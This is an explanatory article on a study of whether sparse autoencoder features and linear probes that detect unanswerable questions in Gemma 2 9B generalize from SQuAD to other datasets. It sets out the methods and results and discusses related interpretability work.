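# Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize? The Answerability Case Study of Heindrich, Torr, Barez and Thost

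## What did the study ask, and how was the test built?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to break up a language model's internal activity into a very large number of units, called features. Each feature switches on for only a small share of the text the model processes, and a person who reads those passages can often give it a name, such as "flattery" or "bug in computer code". The training needs no labels, so nobody has to decide beforehand which concepts to look for. That made SAEs one of the main tools of interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what goes on inside neural networks.

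In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Lovis Heindrich, Philip Torr, Fazl Barez and Veronika Thost asked whether a feature named for an abstract concept detects that concept wherever it appears. Such a feature should work in a passage about history as well as in a line of algebra. If it works on only one dataset, it may stand for something narrower that happens to accompany the concept there. The researchers searched one dataset for features that separate answerable from unanswerable questions, then tested the same features, without retraining, on four datasets of other kinds. They ran the same test on linear probes, an older method that takes less compute.

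The project began as an attempt to trace the circuits behind SAE features, meaning the earlier parts of the model that cause a feature to switch on. Heindrich proposed it on Manifund, a site where donors pay for research projects. Researchers usually explain a feature by reading text that activates it, and Heindrich warned in the proposal that such explanations can be too broad or wrong. Heindrich collected datasets on cybersecurity, sycophancy, bias and answerability, picked out features for each, and looked for their circuits in Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google. The circuits were spread over many components, and the features worked on some examples from a domain but not on others. Heindrich then turned to what the features stand for, since it makes little sense to explain what causes a feature before knowing that. The work took eight months instead of the planned three.

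### Residual stream, linear probe, SAE

A typical language model processes text in layers. For each token (a word or a piece of one), it carries a vector of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the communication channel between layers.

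A linear probe is a classifier that works on this vector. If $x$ is the residual stream at one token, the probe computes

$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b$$

with one weight in $w$ for each dimension of $x$. Scores above a threshold get one label and scores below it get the other. To train the probe is to choose $w$ and $b$ so that the labels come out right on a set of examples whose answers somebody has already supplied.

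An SAE has two halves. The study used SAEs that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, had trained and released, and those have the form

$$f(x) = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a list of feature values, many times longer than $x$, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from the few nonzero values. JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$, which differs from feature to feature, and otherwise replaces it with zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced this function to SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* because a feature's raw value is often small but positive when what the feature represents is absent. The older ReLU function zeroes only negative values, so it keeps these false positives.

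Training minimises the loss

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where the squared distance measures how badly the SAE has rebuilt the activations, and $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ counts the active features. The number $\lambda$ is the price of each active feature. More active features allow a closer reconstruction, so the two terms pull against each other. Neither of them refers to any human concept. That features line up with recognisable concepts at all is something researchers found by looking.

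### Why a linear probe should win at home

A feature's pre-activation is its value before JumpReLU acts on it. For feature $i$ this is $w_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $w_i$ is one row of the encoder matrix, and so it has exactly the form of a linear probe's score. The study's basic instrument, the 1-sparse SAE probe, reads one such value and fits a slope $a$ and an intercept $c$:

$$a\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i) + c = (a\,w_i) \cdot x + (a\,b_i + c)$$

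The right-hand side is again a linear probe. The SAE sets its direction in activation space, so only the scale and offset need to be fitted. An ordinary linear probe can use any direction, including every direction in the SAE. Given enough data and careful fitting, it should therefore do at least as well as the best single feature on questions like those it was trained on, so Heindrich and colleagues treat it as an upper bound in-domain. The same holds for a k-sparse probe, which fits a weight for each of k features, because a weighted sum of linear scores is also linear.

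A probe that reads a single feature after JumpReLU (its post-activation value) still separates examples along the same direction as one that reads the pre-activation value, because JumpReLU never reverses the order of two inputs. But JumpReLU sets every value below its threshold to zero, so the probe can't tell those examples apart. Many features were inactive at the token where the study measured them, and the search found fewer useful features with post-activations. The main results therefore use pre-activations.

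### Why sparse features might still transfer better

The hope is that classifiers built on SAE features will work on data unlike the training set. A linear probe has thousands of weights, and training adjusts them to whatever separates the two labels in the examples. Some of that will be the concept, but some may be an accident of the dataset, such as how the writers of its unanswerable questions tended to phrase them. A probe that relies on that phrasing will fail on questions without it. Gurnee and colleagues made this argument for sparse probes on individual neurons, because a classifier with little capacity has less room to memorise patterns that merely correlate with the property of interest. Heindrich and colleagues applied this method to SAE features instead of neurons.

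Another point in favour of SAE features is that their directions are learned from billions of tokens of general text, without answerability labels. If the model has a general-purpose direction for "this question has no answer", the SAE might have isolated it, and a small labelled dataset would then be needed only to find it. The Alignment Forum post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* makes a similar argument. An SAE loses information about the activations, so its probes should do worse when data is plentiful, but a short list of meaningful features could more than make up for the loss where a full probe is hard to train. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the idea seriously enough to use transfer to new data, in their case for detecting harmful requests, as a test of whether SAEs were worth pursuing.

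The argument assumes that the SAE contains one feature for the general concept, but minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee this. Several narrow features, each for one kind of unanswerable question, might reconstruct the activations with an equally low loss.

### Why answerability

In this study, a question is answerable if the model has what it needs to answer it, either in the text it has received or in its own knowledge. Heindrich and colleagues chose this concept because it occurs in very different tasks and looks different in each. Much earlier work on SAE features had dealt with sentiment, the language of a text or points of grammar, which can mostly be identified from the wording. Whether a question is answerable, by contrast, can depend on arithmetic or on knowing who somebody is. Researchers who had tested whether features transfer had mostly translated the same material into other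 languages.

There was also good reason to think language models represent answerability in a form a linear probe can read. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on the last hidden layer of three instruction-tuned models, using 800 questions at a time. With a standard prompt, the classifiers scored above 75% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, for every model and dataset, even though the models often invented an answer. A classifier trained on one dataset was less accurate on the other two but stayed well above a baseline that read the model's input layer, where context has not yet affected how a word is represented. Slobodkin and colleagues took this as a sign of an abstract answerability subspace. When they erased the direction from one model's activations, the model got worse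 at declining unanswerable questions, so the direction seems to affect behaviour too.

Heindrich and colleagues used three datasets, all consisting of passages with questions about them, and left questions without a supporting passage for future work. Transfer between such datasets is a fairly easy test of generalization for an abstract concept like answerability.

### The five datasets

Heindrich and colleagues kept three reading datasets and built two sets of their own that depart further from the format.

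| Dataset | Examples | An answerable case | An unanswerable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2,000 for training, 1,800 for testing | A passage on the first beer pump in England; the question asks when John Lofting was born | A passage on mergers of the Hauptschule, a type of German school, from 2010/2011; the question asks when it was last combined with two other types |
| IDK | 484 | Singapore has reported 16 deaths; where are the deaths? | A report shows the arrest of the prime suspect; where was the arrest? |
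| BoolQ_3L | 2,000 for training, 2,000 for testing | ABC has renewed *Grey's Anatomy* for a fifteenth season; is season 14 the last? | A passage on the Discover credit card; are pasilla and poblano chiles the same? |
| Equations | 2,000 | n = 53, v = 90; n / v = | n = 17, u = 38; n * t = |
| Celebrities | 600 | Somebody mentions an article about the actor Gerard Butler and asks for the actor's age | The same words, with the name Tania Scott |

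In SQuAD, the passage for an unanswerable question is on the right subject but lacks the answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, had crowdworkers write more than 50,000 such questions, designed to look answerable. Heindrich and colleagues used SQuAD as their main training set and took the data split and prompt wording from Slobodkin and colleagues.

IDK, short for "I don't know", pairs SQuAD-style questions with much shorter passages. The passage in the example above names no place, so a feature that only detected place names would get it right. Elior Sulem and colleagues published the data in 2021. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) cites their work for the finding that systems trained on SQuAD do poorly on examples from other sources.

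BoolQ_3L adds a third label, "I don't know", to yes/no questions. In *Yes, No or IDK*, Sulem, Hay and Roth (2022) give a subtle example in which a woman married a lawyer from New York and the question is whether she married in New York. The chile question in the table is much less subtle. Heindrich and colleagues say the unanswerable items pair a question with the passage from a similar item, which yields only one kind of unanswerability and possibly lower-quality data.

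Sorting the equation problems into solvable and unsolvable requires no reading comprehension. A problem is unsolvable if its last line contains a letter with no value, so one could sort the whole set by checking whether each letter in that line appeared earlier.

The celebrity questions come with no text that could contain the answer, so whether they are answerable depends on whether the model has facts about the person in memory. Heindrich and colleagues listed the 1,000 most popular actors since 1990, ranked by the number of ratings their films had received on the film database IMDb, and made up the other names from common North American first names and surnames. Only the name changes from question to question. The labels use fame to approximate what the model has in memory, so some may be wrong. Gemma may lack the age of an actor on the list, and a made-up name may belong to a real person.

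Some of these datasets require a more abstract feature than others. A feature that detects when the passage lacks the answer could work on SQuAD, IDK and BoolQ_3L but be useless on the celebrity questions, where the passage never contains the person's age, whether or not the person is famous.

### The procedure

Heindrich and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2, which Google trained further to follow requests in a chat. They do not state its size, but it must be the 9-billion-parameter model, because Lieberum and colleagues released SAEs for an instruction-tuned model only at that size. Those SAEs cover layers 9, 20 and 31 of the model's 42, in widths of about 16,000 and 131,000 features. Heindrich and colleagues chose the wider ones at layers 20 and 31 because they assumed that a concept as abstract as answerability would appear in the middle of the model or later. Lieberum and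 colleagues had trained these SAEs on 8 billion tokens of ordinary documents, wrapped in the markers that frame a user's message and the model's reply.

Heindrich and colleagues had few other models and SAEs to choose from. They also tried unofficial SAEs for one of Meta's Llama models, but found no feature that detected answerability well enough, even in-domain. The smaller Gemma 2 model and the base models gave weak results. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) have since released SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*.

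The search for features started from 2,000 SQuAD questions, half of them answerable. Heindrich and colleagues ran the prompt for each question through Gemma and recorded the value of every SAE feature at the last token, by which point the model has processed both the passage and the question. They then scored each feature separately by five-fold cross-validation. They split the questions into five parts, fitted a slope and an intercept on four, measured accuracy on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been left out once. For the features with the best scores, they fitted a final slope and intercept, then tested these probes on the SQuAD test questions and the four other datasets. They kept the slope, the intercept and the threshold between the two labels fixed across all the tests, which matters for interpreting the failures. They also ran the whole procedure in the other direction,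 with 2,000 BoolQ_3L questions as the training set.

The linear probes used the same training data and cross-validation. A probe with so many weights easily overfits, so Heindrich and colleagues trained it with regularization, a penalty on large weights, and tried 26 strengths between 0.0001 and 1. They repeated the training on ten different random samples of questions to see how much a probe's performance on other datasets depends on its training examples. To check the effect of wording, they also rewrote the SQuAD prompt in five ways, for example by replacing "passage" and "question" with "excerpt" and "inquiry", and tested both methods on the rewritten prompts.

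If single features are too narrow, several together might cover the concept, so Heindrich and colleagues also searched for groups of up to five. Testing every group was infeasible because 131,072 features form more than 10²³ groups of five, so they built the groups step by step. At each step, they added each of the 500 best single features to each of the 50 best groups from the previous step, which gave at most 25,000 combinations, and kept the best for the next step. This search would never consider two features that are useless alone but informative together.

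A linear probe fits far more numbers to the labels than a 1-sparse probe, which fits only two. *HalluSAE* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations with SAEs for the same model, Gemma 2 9B, gives 131,072 features as 36.6 times the width of the residual stream, so a linear probe there has roughly 3,580 weights. That is more than the 2,000 training questions, so without regularization the probe could usually fit them all perfectly even if the labels were random.

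Choosing the best of 131,072 features is also a kind of fitting, but luck alone would raise the best score only slightly. If every feature's answers were random, the best feature would get only about 55% of 2,000 questions right, far below the roughly 80% that the best real features achieved. A feature that scores well on SQuAD therefore responds to a real property of SQuAD's questions, though that property may be a quirk of the dataset rather than answerability.

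## Where did SAE features and linear probes transfer, and where did they fail?

As expected, linear probes did better than SAE features on SQuAD itself. At layer 31, the best single features classified about 80% of the questions correctly and linear probes 85 to 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. Heindrich and colleagues see this as an advantage of linear probes when labelled examples from the right domain are available.

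On the other four datasets, neither method consistently outperformed the other. The table shows the layer 31 results for features and linear probes from SQuAD.

| Test set | Result at layer 31 |
|---|---|
| SQuAD (in-domain) | The best features reached about 80%, linear probes about 90% |
| Equations | Several features and the linear probe reached high accuracy |
| IDK | A few features matched the linear probe |
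| Celebrities | A few features did well; the linear probe did badly |
| BoolQ_3L | The features did badly |

A dataset's surface similarity to SQuAD did not predict these results well. The SAE features failed on BoolQ_3L, even though it also consists of passages with questions about them. Both methods did well on the equations, which have no passage and hardly any words.

The IDK result offers some evidence that sparse features transfer better. The linear probe was up to ten points ahead on SQuAD and only level with the best features on IDK, so it must have lost more accuracy in the transfer. But IDK has only 484 questions, so chance can move a score by about four percentage points in either direction, and either method could be slightly better despite the tie.

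The celebrity questions are the only dataset on which SAE features clearly outperformed linear probes at layer 31. The passages in this dataset never contain the answer, so a feature that does well on both SQuAD and these questions must respond to something other than whether the answer is missing from the passage. That could be an incidental difference between the two groups of names.

### Layer 20

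Heindrich and colleagues repeated the test at layer 20, about halfway through the model, and results were generally worse. Accuracy on the equations fell considerably. Both SAE features and linear probes scored lowest on the celebrity questions, where only one of the top features did better than chance.

That exception led them to suspect that the model has special features for knowledge about celebrities, which a search on SQuAD doesn't rank near the top. They therefore searched each dataset separately, using its own labels. Every dataset had at least one feature with an accuracy above 80%. The good features at layer 20 for BoolQ_3L, the equations and the celebrity questions were different from those the SQuAD search had found.

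These scores are too high to be due to chance, even on the smaller datasets, so layer 20 contained the information needed to sort the celebrity questions, but the features from SQuAD didn't capture it.

Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the standard way of finding features can easily fail even when good features exist. This is true within each dataset, but it doesn't show that the SAE has a general answerability feature that the search missed. A feature that separates answerable from unanswerable celebrity questions may just respond to famous names, which would make it useless on algebra. Searching one dataset at a time isn't enough to distinguish such a feature from a general one.

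Heindrich et al. also see some potential for SAEs because good features exist for datasets on which linear probes fail. But that comparison is uneven, because the search for those features used labels from the test dataset, while the linear probes were trained only on SQuAD. A linear probe trained on the same labels from the celebrity dataset should do at least as well as any single feature.

### Changing the training data

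When Heindrich and colleagues trained on 2,000 BoolQ_3L questions instead, transfer was considerably worse for both methods, even though the task and the number of training questions were the same. The ranking of the top features was also uninformative, because results varied too much from feature to feature. Features therefore transferred poorly between SQuAD and BoolQ_3L in both directions, although each dataset has features that work well on its own questions.

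Linear probes were also sensitive to much smaller changes. Their accuracy on the other datasets varied strongly across ten random training samples from SQuAD. Heindrich and colleagues take this as a sign that transfer depends heavily on minor differences in the training data. A single probe is therefore an unreliable baseline, because a feature might outperform the probe trained on one sample but not the probe trained on another, so they also report the median and quartiles over the ten samples.

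SAE features should be steadier in this respect, because the SAE's training fixed their directions before anyone chose a labelled dataset. But which feature scores best still depends on the sample. With 2,000 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of almost one percentage point, so features with nearly equal scores could change rank if the search used other questions. The ten repeats measured variation only in linear probes, so they don't show how often a new sample would change the top-ranked feature.

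### Groups of features

Since the datasets differ so much, Heindrich and colleagues thought that a group of features might generalize better than any single feature. Groups of up to five features improved accuracy on the training dataset, but on the other datasets they did no better than the best single feature, and in some settings larger groups did worse. The strongest feature in a group largely determined the group's accuracy.

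The best single feature is a high standard for a group to meet, since it is the one that transferred best. A group could still do better than a typical feature. But the search added features to a group because they raised its accuracy on the training questions. It did not favour features that cover kinds of unanswerable question missing from SQuAD, which would have been the useful additions for the equations or the celebrity questions.

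### How similar are the directions?

An SAE feature and a linear probe each have a direction in activation space, so one can measure how closely two of them agree. Heindrich and colleagues used cosine similarity, which for two directions $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Heindrich et al. used the encoder weights as the direction of an SAE feature and the trained weights as the direction of a linear probe.

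Linear probes trained on different samples were very similar to one another. SAE features were only slightly similar to linear probes, and even less similar to other SAE features. The most accurate feature was also the closest to the linear probes, though the similarity was still low.

Two features with a low cosine similarity can still agree on most questions. If each is right on 80% of the questions, they must agree on at least 60% of them, whatever their directions. In a space of about 3,580 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine between -0.02 and 0.02, so even a slight similarity may be well above chance.

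The linear probes from the ten samples point in nearly the same direction but transfer unevenly. The remaining differences between their directions may explain why. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.9, each has a component of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$ perpendicular to the other. That component may hardly affect the scores on SQuAD but change them substantially on a dataset whose activations vary along it.

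Larger groups of features came closer to the linear probes. Heindrich and colleagues call this weak evidence that a linear probe learns a specialised direction that combines more general SAE features. A simpler explanation is that they chose each feature for a group because it helped on SQuAD, and a classifier that gets better on SQuAD tends to move towards the direction that works best there. This would happen whether or not the individual features were general.

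### Wording, activations and other models

Both methods still worked when Heindrich and colleagues reworded the SQuAD prompt, so neither depended on the exact template. Rewording a prompt is a much smaller change than switching datasets, so this result is little evidence of transfer.

Reading the features after JumpReLU instead of before didn't change the overall result either. Fewer features were useful, but some of them still transferred well.

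The findings on transfer come from a single model, Gemma 2 9B, and from SAEs at two of its layers, because a feature has to work on one dataset before anyone can test whether it transfers. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B and on the base models, the best features reached only about 70% accuracy on answerability, and the search on a Llama 3 model found none that was good enough. Heindrich and colleagues had checked their set-up by looking for features related to bias, as earlier researchers had done, so a basic fault in the search is less likely. The failure could come from the model, its SAEs or the way they were trained.

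### Two abstracts and a later summary

In the February 2025 abstract, Heindrich and colleagues wrote that SAE features transferred inconsistently out-of-domain and that linear probes "similarly show high variance". In the abstract dated September 2025, they dropped the remark about linear probes and wrote instead that the performance of SAE features varied "from almost random to outperforming residual stream probes". They used the same wording in the version for a 2025 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

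Both abstracts report that linear probes do better in-domain, and both call for ways to predict whether a feature will generalize. The later one also calls for robust evaluation methods. The results from the ten training samples contradict an impression that readers could get from the later abstract alone, that linear probes are a stable standard which the better SAE features exceed.

Heindrich gave more detail in a closing report to the project's funders on Manifund. Some features generalized better than linear probes from one particular dataset to another, and others performed close to chance. No feature reliably did better than the linear probe on all the out-of-domain data.

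Heindrich's summary is compatible with the September abstract, which claims only that some feature beats the linear probe on at least one dataset, and it can be a different feature each time. The summary applies a stricter test, which is whether any single feature beats the probe on every dataset. Although none did, the probe isn't always the better choice. On the celebrity questions at layer 31, the probe was clearly worse than the best features.

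### Choosing a feature in advance

Someone with labelled questions only from SQuAD can't tell which feature will best detect a new kind of unanswerable question. A statement such as "a few features matched the linear probe on IDK" describes features chosen after seeing their IDK scores, so it shows that such features exist, but not that this person would have chosen one of them.

Picking the best feature afterwards also makes features look better than they are. If ten features were equally good, the best score among them would still exceed their true accuracy, because some scores come out high by chance. The celebrity questions add another risk because they differ only in the name. A feature might respond to how unusual a name is rather than to whether the question is answerable. The slope fitted on SQuAD would then determine whether the feature labels unusual names "unanswerable" or the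 reverse, and it could get this right by accident. With several such features, it would not be surprising if one did well.

One way to choose a feature is by its accuracy on the training data. At layer 31, the three most accurate features on SQuAD transferred better than the others. Heindrich and colleagues found that in the other settings, only the top-ranked feature did. Choosing the top-ranked feature is therefore sensible, but these results show only that it transfers better than other features, not that it beats a linear probe.

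A few labels from the new domain would help identify features that transfer. Fifty labelled examples are usually enough to distinguish a feature with 80% accuracy from one at chance, though far too few to fit thousands of weights without heavy regularization. But the same fifty examples could also be used to choose among ten linear probes trained on different SQuAD samples. Since transfer varies so much between those probes, choosing among them might help just as much as choosing among features.

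## Why would a feature that works on one dataset fail on another?

Heindrich and colleagues conclude that good answerability features exist and that the standard search misses them. They suspect that SAEs have poor training objectives and split complex concepts into several features. If so, better SAEs or a better search would fix the problem. But the good features came from a separate search of each dataset, and the features from different datasets may have nothing in common.

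Chance can't explain their accuracies of over 80%, even on IDK with its 484 questions. If half of them are answerable, a feature unrelated to answerability gets 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/484} \approx 0.023$. The best of 131,072 such features would come out about 4.4 standard deviations higher:

$$0.5 + 4.4 \times 0.023 \approx 0.60$$

The calculation treats the features as independent, and any overlap between them would lower the best score further.

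A feature could easily reach 80% by responding to a cue peculiar to one dataset, though. A feature that responds to a letter's first appearance would classify all the equations correctly, and one that responds to a change of subject between passage and question would do well on BoolQ_3L, but neither would work on the other dataset. A single feature that scores well on all five datasets would be evidence for a general answerability feature.

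### Cues that go with the label

The search selects any feature that separates the two groups of examples, whatever the reason. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined how often this misleads researchers in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Several research teams had identified "reasoning features" by comparing step-by-step reasoning with other text. Ma and colleagues repeated that search in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, keeping the 100 features with the largest difference in activation each time. They then inserted a few of the words that most activate each feature into ordinary web text, and between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. Some of these effects were weak, since the paper counted any rise of at least 0.2 standard deviations, but in the combinations for its main models, 23 to 66 of the 100 features rose by at least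 0.8 standard deviations.

For the features that passed this test, Ma and colleagues had a language model guess what each one responds to and write counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that were meant to activate the feature, and others were paraphrases that kept the reasoning but were meant to leave the feature inactive. None of the 248 features they examined counted as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The standard was strict, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly would also fail.

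Ma and colleagues also offer a reason why SAEs might favour such cues. In their simplified model, an activation on reasoning text is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is a random vector that differs from text to text, spread over many other directions and with an average squared length of 1. The sparsity penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute feature values. The best code under this penalty moves every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and deletes those that are smaller than that. Suppose $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and $g$ covers 100 directions. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The other coordinates are typically around 0.1, so the cut-off of 0.2 deletes nearly all of them, and less than 6% of that part's squared length survives. Both parts were equally strong at the start.

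This argument applies only loosely to the answerability study. Heindrich and colleagues mostly read pre-activations, before the SAE sets anything to zero, so the penalty could affect their results only by changing the directions the SAE learned. Ma and colleagues assume perfect directions and present the model as motivation for their experiments.

SQuAD's answerable and unanswerable prompts also offer fewer cues to tell them apart than reasoning text and web pages do, since those differ in vocabulary, layout and subject. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that uses only how often each word occurs in a prompt. On SQuAD and three other datasets, its AUC (the chance that it scores a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one) was at least 0.44 below that of a linear probe on the model's activations. Since AUC can't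 exceed 1, the word classifier reached at most 0.56, little better than guessing.

So if SQuAD has a cue, it probably lies in how the question relates to the passage. The cue is probably not shared vocabulary, because that should have worked even better on BoolQ_3L, where unanswerable questions are paired with passages written for other questions. A feature that responds when one detail of the question conflicts with the passage fits the results better. It would do well on SQuAD, where writers made unanswerable questions look answerable, but could miss the cruder mismatches in BoolQ_3L.

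### A split or missing feature

Feature splitting happens when several narrow features in a large SAE replace one general feature of a smaller SAE. In a related problem called absorption, a feature for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a feature specific to that word is active instead, an example given by Paulo and Belrose (2026) in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Answerability might split into one feature for passages that lack the answer, one for undefined letters and one for unknown people. A search on SQuAD would then find only the first.

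That fits the finding that each dataset has its own good features. Heindrich and colleagues used only the widest SAEs available at each layer, where splitting should be most common, but they offer splitting as an untested hypothesis. Feature groups did not transfer better, but this is not evidence against splitting, because the researchers chose the groups only for their accuracy on SQuAD.

The general feature might also be missing from these particular SAEs. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They matched each pair's features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Among nine smaller SAEs on another model, about 35% of the features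 in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

The overlap was smaller for larger SAEs and also depended on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose did not test the JumpReLU type that Heindrich and colleagues used, and their Llama SAEs were trained on the output of one component instead of the residual stream. Still, with differences this large, the absence of a feature from one SAE is weak evidence that the model does not represent the concept.

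The text an SAE is trained on also affects which features it learns. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, studied the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They trained two SAEs on a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one with web text and the other with chat conversations. One feature of the chat SAE reconstructed the refusal direction about as well as 32 features of the web-text SAE. The web-text SAE's feature closest to that direction responded more to mentions of harm, such as the word "bomb", than to harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues think harmful requests are too rare in web text for an SAE to benefit much from having a feature for them.

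The Gemma SAEs in the answerability study were also trained on ordinary documents inside chat markers. Few such documents end with a question the preceding passage doesn't answer, so learning a feature for unanswerable questions may have done little to reduce the SAEs' training loss. The refusal experiment used one small model and one SAE per training set, so the size of the effect may differ with other models or SAEs.

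But faults in an SAE can't be the whole explanation, because linear probes, which don't use the SAE, also transferred unevenly and did badly on the celebrity questions.

### Several kinds of unanswerable question

The model itself may lack a single concept of answerability. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found SAE features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model knows about a person or thing. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They scored each feature by subtracting the share of known entities that activate it from the share of unknown ones, or the reverse. They then ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of entity, which favours general features over those that work well on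 only one type.

The top "unknown" feature responds to the invented film title "20 Angry Men", and the top "known" feature responds to the real title, "12 Angry Men". When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction to the activations of the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it declined to answer nearly every question. The effect was weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model.

This supports Heindrich and colleagues' guess that Gemma has special features for knowledge about celebrities. It also shows that SAE features can generalize across quite different subjects, at least when researchers use labels from every subject to select features that do. But there is no obvious reason for a feature that detects unknown names to activate when a passage about a school lacks a date. Ferrando and colleagues warn that what they found may be specific to recalling facts. They also read these features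 at the last token of the name, while Heindrich and colleagues read theirs at the end of the prompt, two sentences later. Later layers could combine several such signals into a general one, which would fit with transfer being better at layer 31 than at layer 20.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, warn against treating unanswerability as one category. They distinguish questions that break a formal rule, such as division by zero, from questions that the given evidence doesn't settle and questions with a false premise. For each of 11 models, they computed one direction for impossible mathematics prompts and another for impossible code prompts. These directions separated possible from impossible prompts with a mean AUC of 0.939. They were almost at right angles to the direction for refusing harmful requests, with a mean cosine of 0.087, so signals that could each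 lead a model to decline a question can have different directions.

Du and Hu's scheme groups the equations with the three reading datasets because an answer could exist but the prompt doesn't determine it, whereas a question about the age of a made-up actor has a false premise. This grouping matches the linear probe's results at layer 31, where the probe did well on the equations and badly on the celebrity questions. It doesn't explain why features from SQuAD failed on BoolQ_3L.

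Kamiński and colleagues tested more directly which kinds of unanswerability share a representation. They trained linear probes on six open models and six datasets, two for each of three kinds: mathematics problems that lack a quantity, passages that lack the answer, and questions to which nobody knows the answer. The probes transferred well between datasets of the same kind in every model, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.97 for mathematics and 0.77 to 0.90 for passages. Transfer between mathematics and passages depended on the layer. The AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 at one choice of layer, but at another, those between mathematics and SQuAD ranged from 0.38 to 0.94. An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rank the questions in the wrong order. Results on the equations in Heindrich and colleagues' study were similarly sensitive to the layer.

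Probes for questions that nobody can answer may transfer poorly partly because they learned the vocabulary of their training set. They reached an AUC of about 0.995 on their own dataset, SelfAware, but only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematics datasets. The answerable and unanswerable questions in SelfAware come from different sources, and the word classifier could separate them with an AUC of 0.94. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that word counts could predict, transfer to mathematics rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They consider it unresolved whether the probes detect a separate concept.

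### A direction that transfers with a threshold that doesn't

A probe can also fail on a new dataset even when its direction is good. In this invented example, a probe labels a question "unanswerable" if its score is above 3.

| Dataset | Scores of answerable questions | Scores of unanswerable questions | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 100% | 1 |
| New | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 50% | 1 |

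Every score in the new dataset is 4 points higher, so the probe calls all the questions unanswerable and gets half of them right. Yet it still ranks each unanswerable question above each answerable one, and moving the threshold to 7 would restore perfect accuracy. Such a shift arises whenever the activations in the new dataset differ from the old ones by a constant vector $d$, for example because all the prompts are about algebra:

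$$w \cdot (x + d) + b = (w \cdot x + b) + w \cdot d$$

Heindrich and colleagues kept their thresholds fixed and measured accuracy, so a score near 50% could mean that a direction is useless on the new dataset or that its threshold is in the wrong place. A misplaced threshold can't explain the failures Kamiński and colleagues found, because they measured AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found such shifts in practice. They tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on four datasets of passages and questions: SQuAD, RepLiQA, Natural Questions (NQ) and MuSiQue. They computed candidate directions by subtracting the average activation on answerable questions from the average on unanswerable ones, at each layer and at each token between the end of the prompt and the start of the reply.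 The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passage lacked the answer, so they added each candidate to the activations and measured how much more likely the model became to begin that word. They kept the candidate with the strongest effect and set a threshold on its scores.

They compared the chosen directions with a trained linear classifier. On the dataset it was trained on, the classifier detected about 87% of the unanswerable questions, and the directions detected about 83%. On the datasets not used for training or selection, the classifier's rate fell by an average of 30.2 percentage points, while the directions' rate fell by only 7.4.

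These figures make the directions look better than they are, because a method that labels every question unanswerable will catch all the unanswerable ones. In Llama 3, the SQuAD direction correctly classified 97.9% of the unanswerable questions in MuSiQue but only 16.4% of the answerable ones. The MuSiQue direction made the opposite error on SQuAD, correctly classifying 99.6% of the answerable questions but only 18.5% of the unanswerable ones. A shifted threshold produces this pattern. After Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold using labelled examples from MuSiQue, the SQuAD direction correctly classified about 77% of each group.

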